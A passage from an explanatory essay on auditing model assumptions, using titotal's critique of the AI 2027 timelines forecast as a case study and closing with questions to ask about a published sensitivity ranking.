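| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling equally long |
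|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |

Making AI 60 billion times less capable at the start delays the result by only eight months in the first column. When a Reddit user tried the same change in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

A sensitivity test on the starting horizon would have made the forecast look very robust. The 10% was the input that needed testing, and it originally had no range. In the calculation above, changing it to 5% gives 51 months, and changing it to 15% gives 28. The choice of formula mattered even more. titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

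The forecasters agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical output, and that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they report that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. But they disagreed with most of the criticisms. They still thought it plausible that doublings would speed up, because going from very long tasks to even longer ones may require few new skills. They also defended including factors for which there was little data, because leaving a factor out is also an assumption.

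Titotal was right on the narrow point, because the early dates in that version came much more from the formula than from the data. This doesn't show that the dates were wrong. The group has since replaced the model.

### Does auditing help people attack inconvenient models?

Anyone who dislikes a model's conclusion can use the seven rules against it. Models often have dozens of assumptions, and an auditor can make any of them sound suspicious. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that people exaggerate uncertainty as well as hide it, citing the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. Demands for transparency can also delay regulation. In another case they describe, stakeholders largely rejected a model as a policy tool after an audit of its cost estimates for a large nuclear accident. Rejecting a model may be justified, but people must then decide on some other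 basis that nobody has audited.

The rules also encourage auditors to guess at motives. PLOS's *Whether environmental modellers are wrong* objects that scientists may leave an uncertainty analysis incomplete only because they lack time, computing power or statistical expertise, and that accusing them won't persuade them to do better.

The objection is a good reason to hold critics to the same standard as modellers. Pointing out that an assumption is uncertain is easy, so a critic should also propose a plausible alternative, show how much it changes the result, and share the calculation. titotal did most of this, and Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for giving the forecasters a chance to respond before publication and for sharing the code. The forecasters could then measure the effect of the corrections, which was more useful to readers than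 an argument about whether the model was "bad". Auditors can also leave motives out of it, because they can check whether a range is narrower than the published evidence without knowing who chose it or why.

Even a fair audit of a model doesn't show what to use instead. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's technical criticism but finds the broader conclusions overconfident. The forecasters argue that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That is true if readers can see which parts are intuition; otherwise, the model gives a guess more authority than it deserves.

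### Questions to ask about a published ranking

- Which output did the analyst rank the inputs for, and does the decision depend on that output?
- Where did each range come from, and would the top input stay on top if the narrowest ranges were wider?
- Which inputs stayed fixed, and why?
- Did the inputs vary together, and did the analyst consider that they might be correlated?
- Would another formula that fits the evidence equally well change the ranking or the decision?
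- Is the top input a fact that someone could measure, something that policy can change, or a value judgment?
- Can an outsider rerun the analysis?
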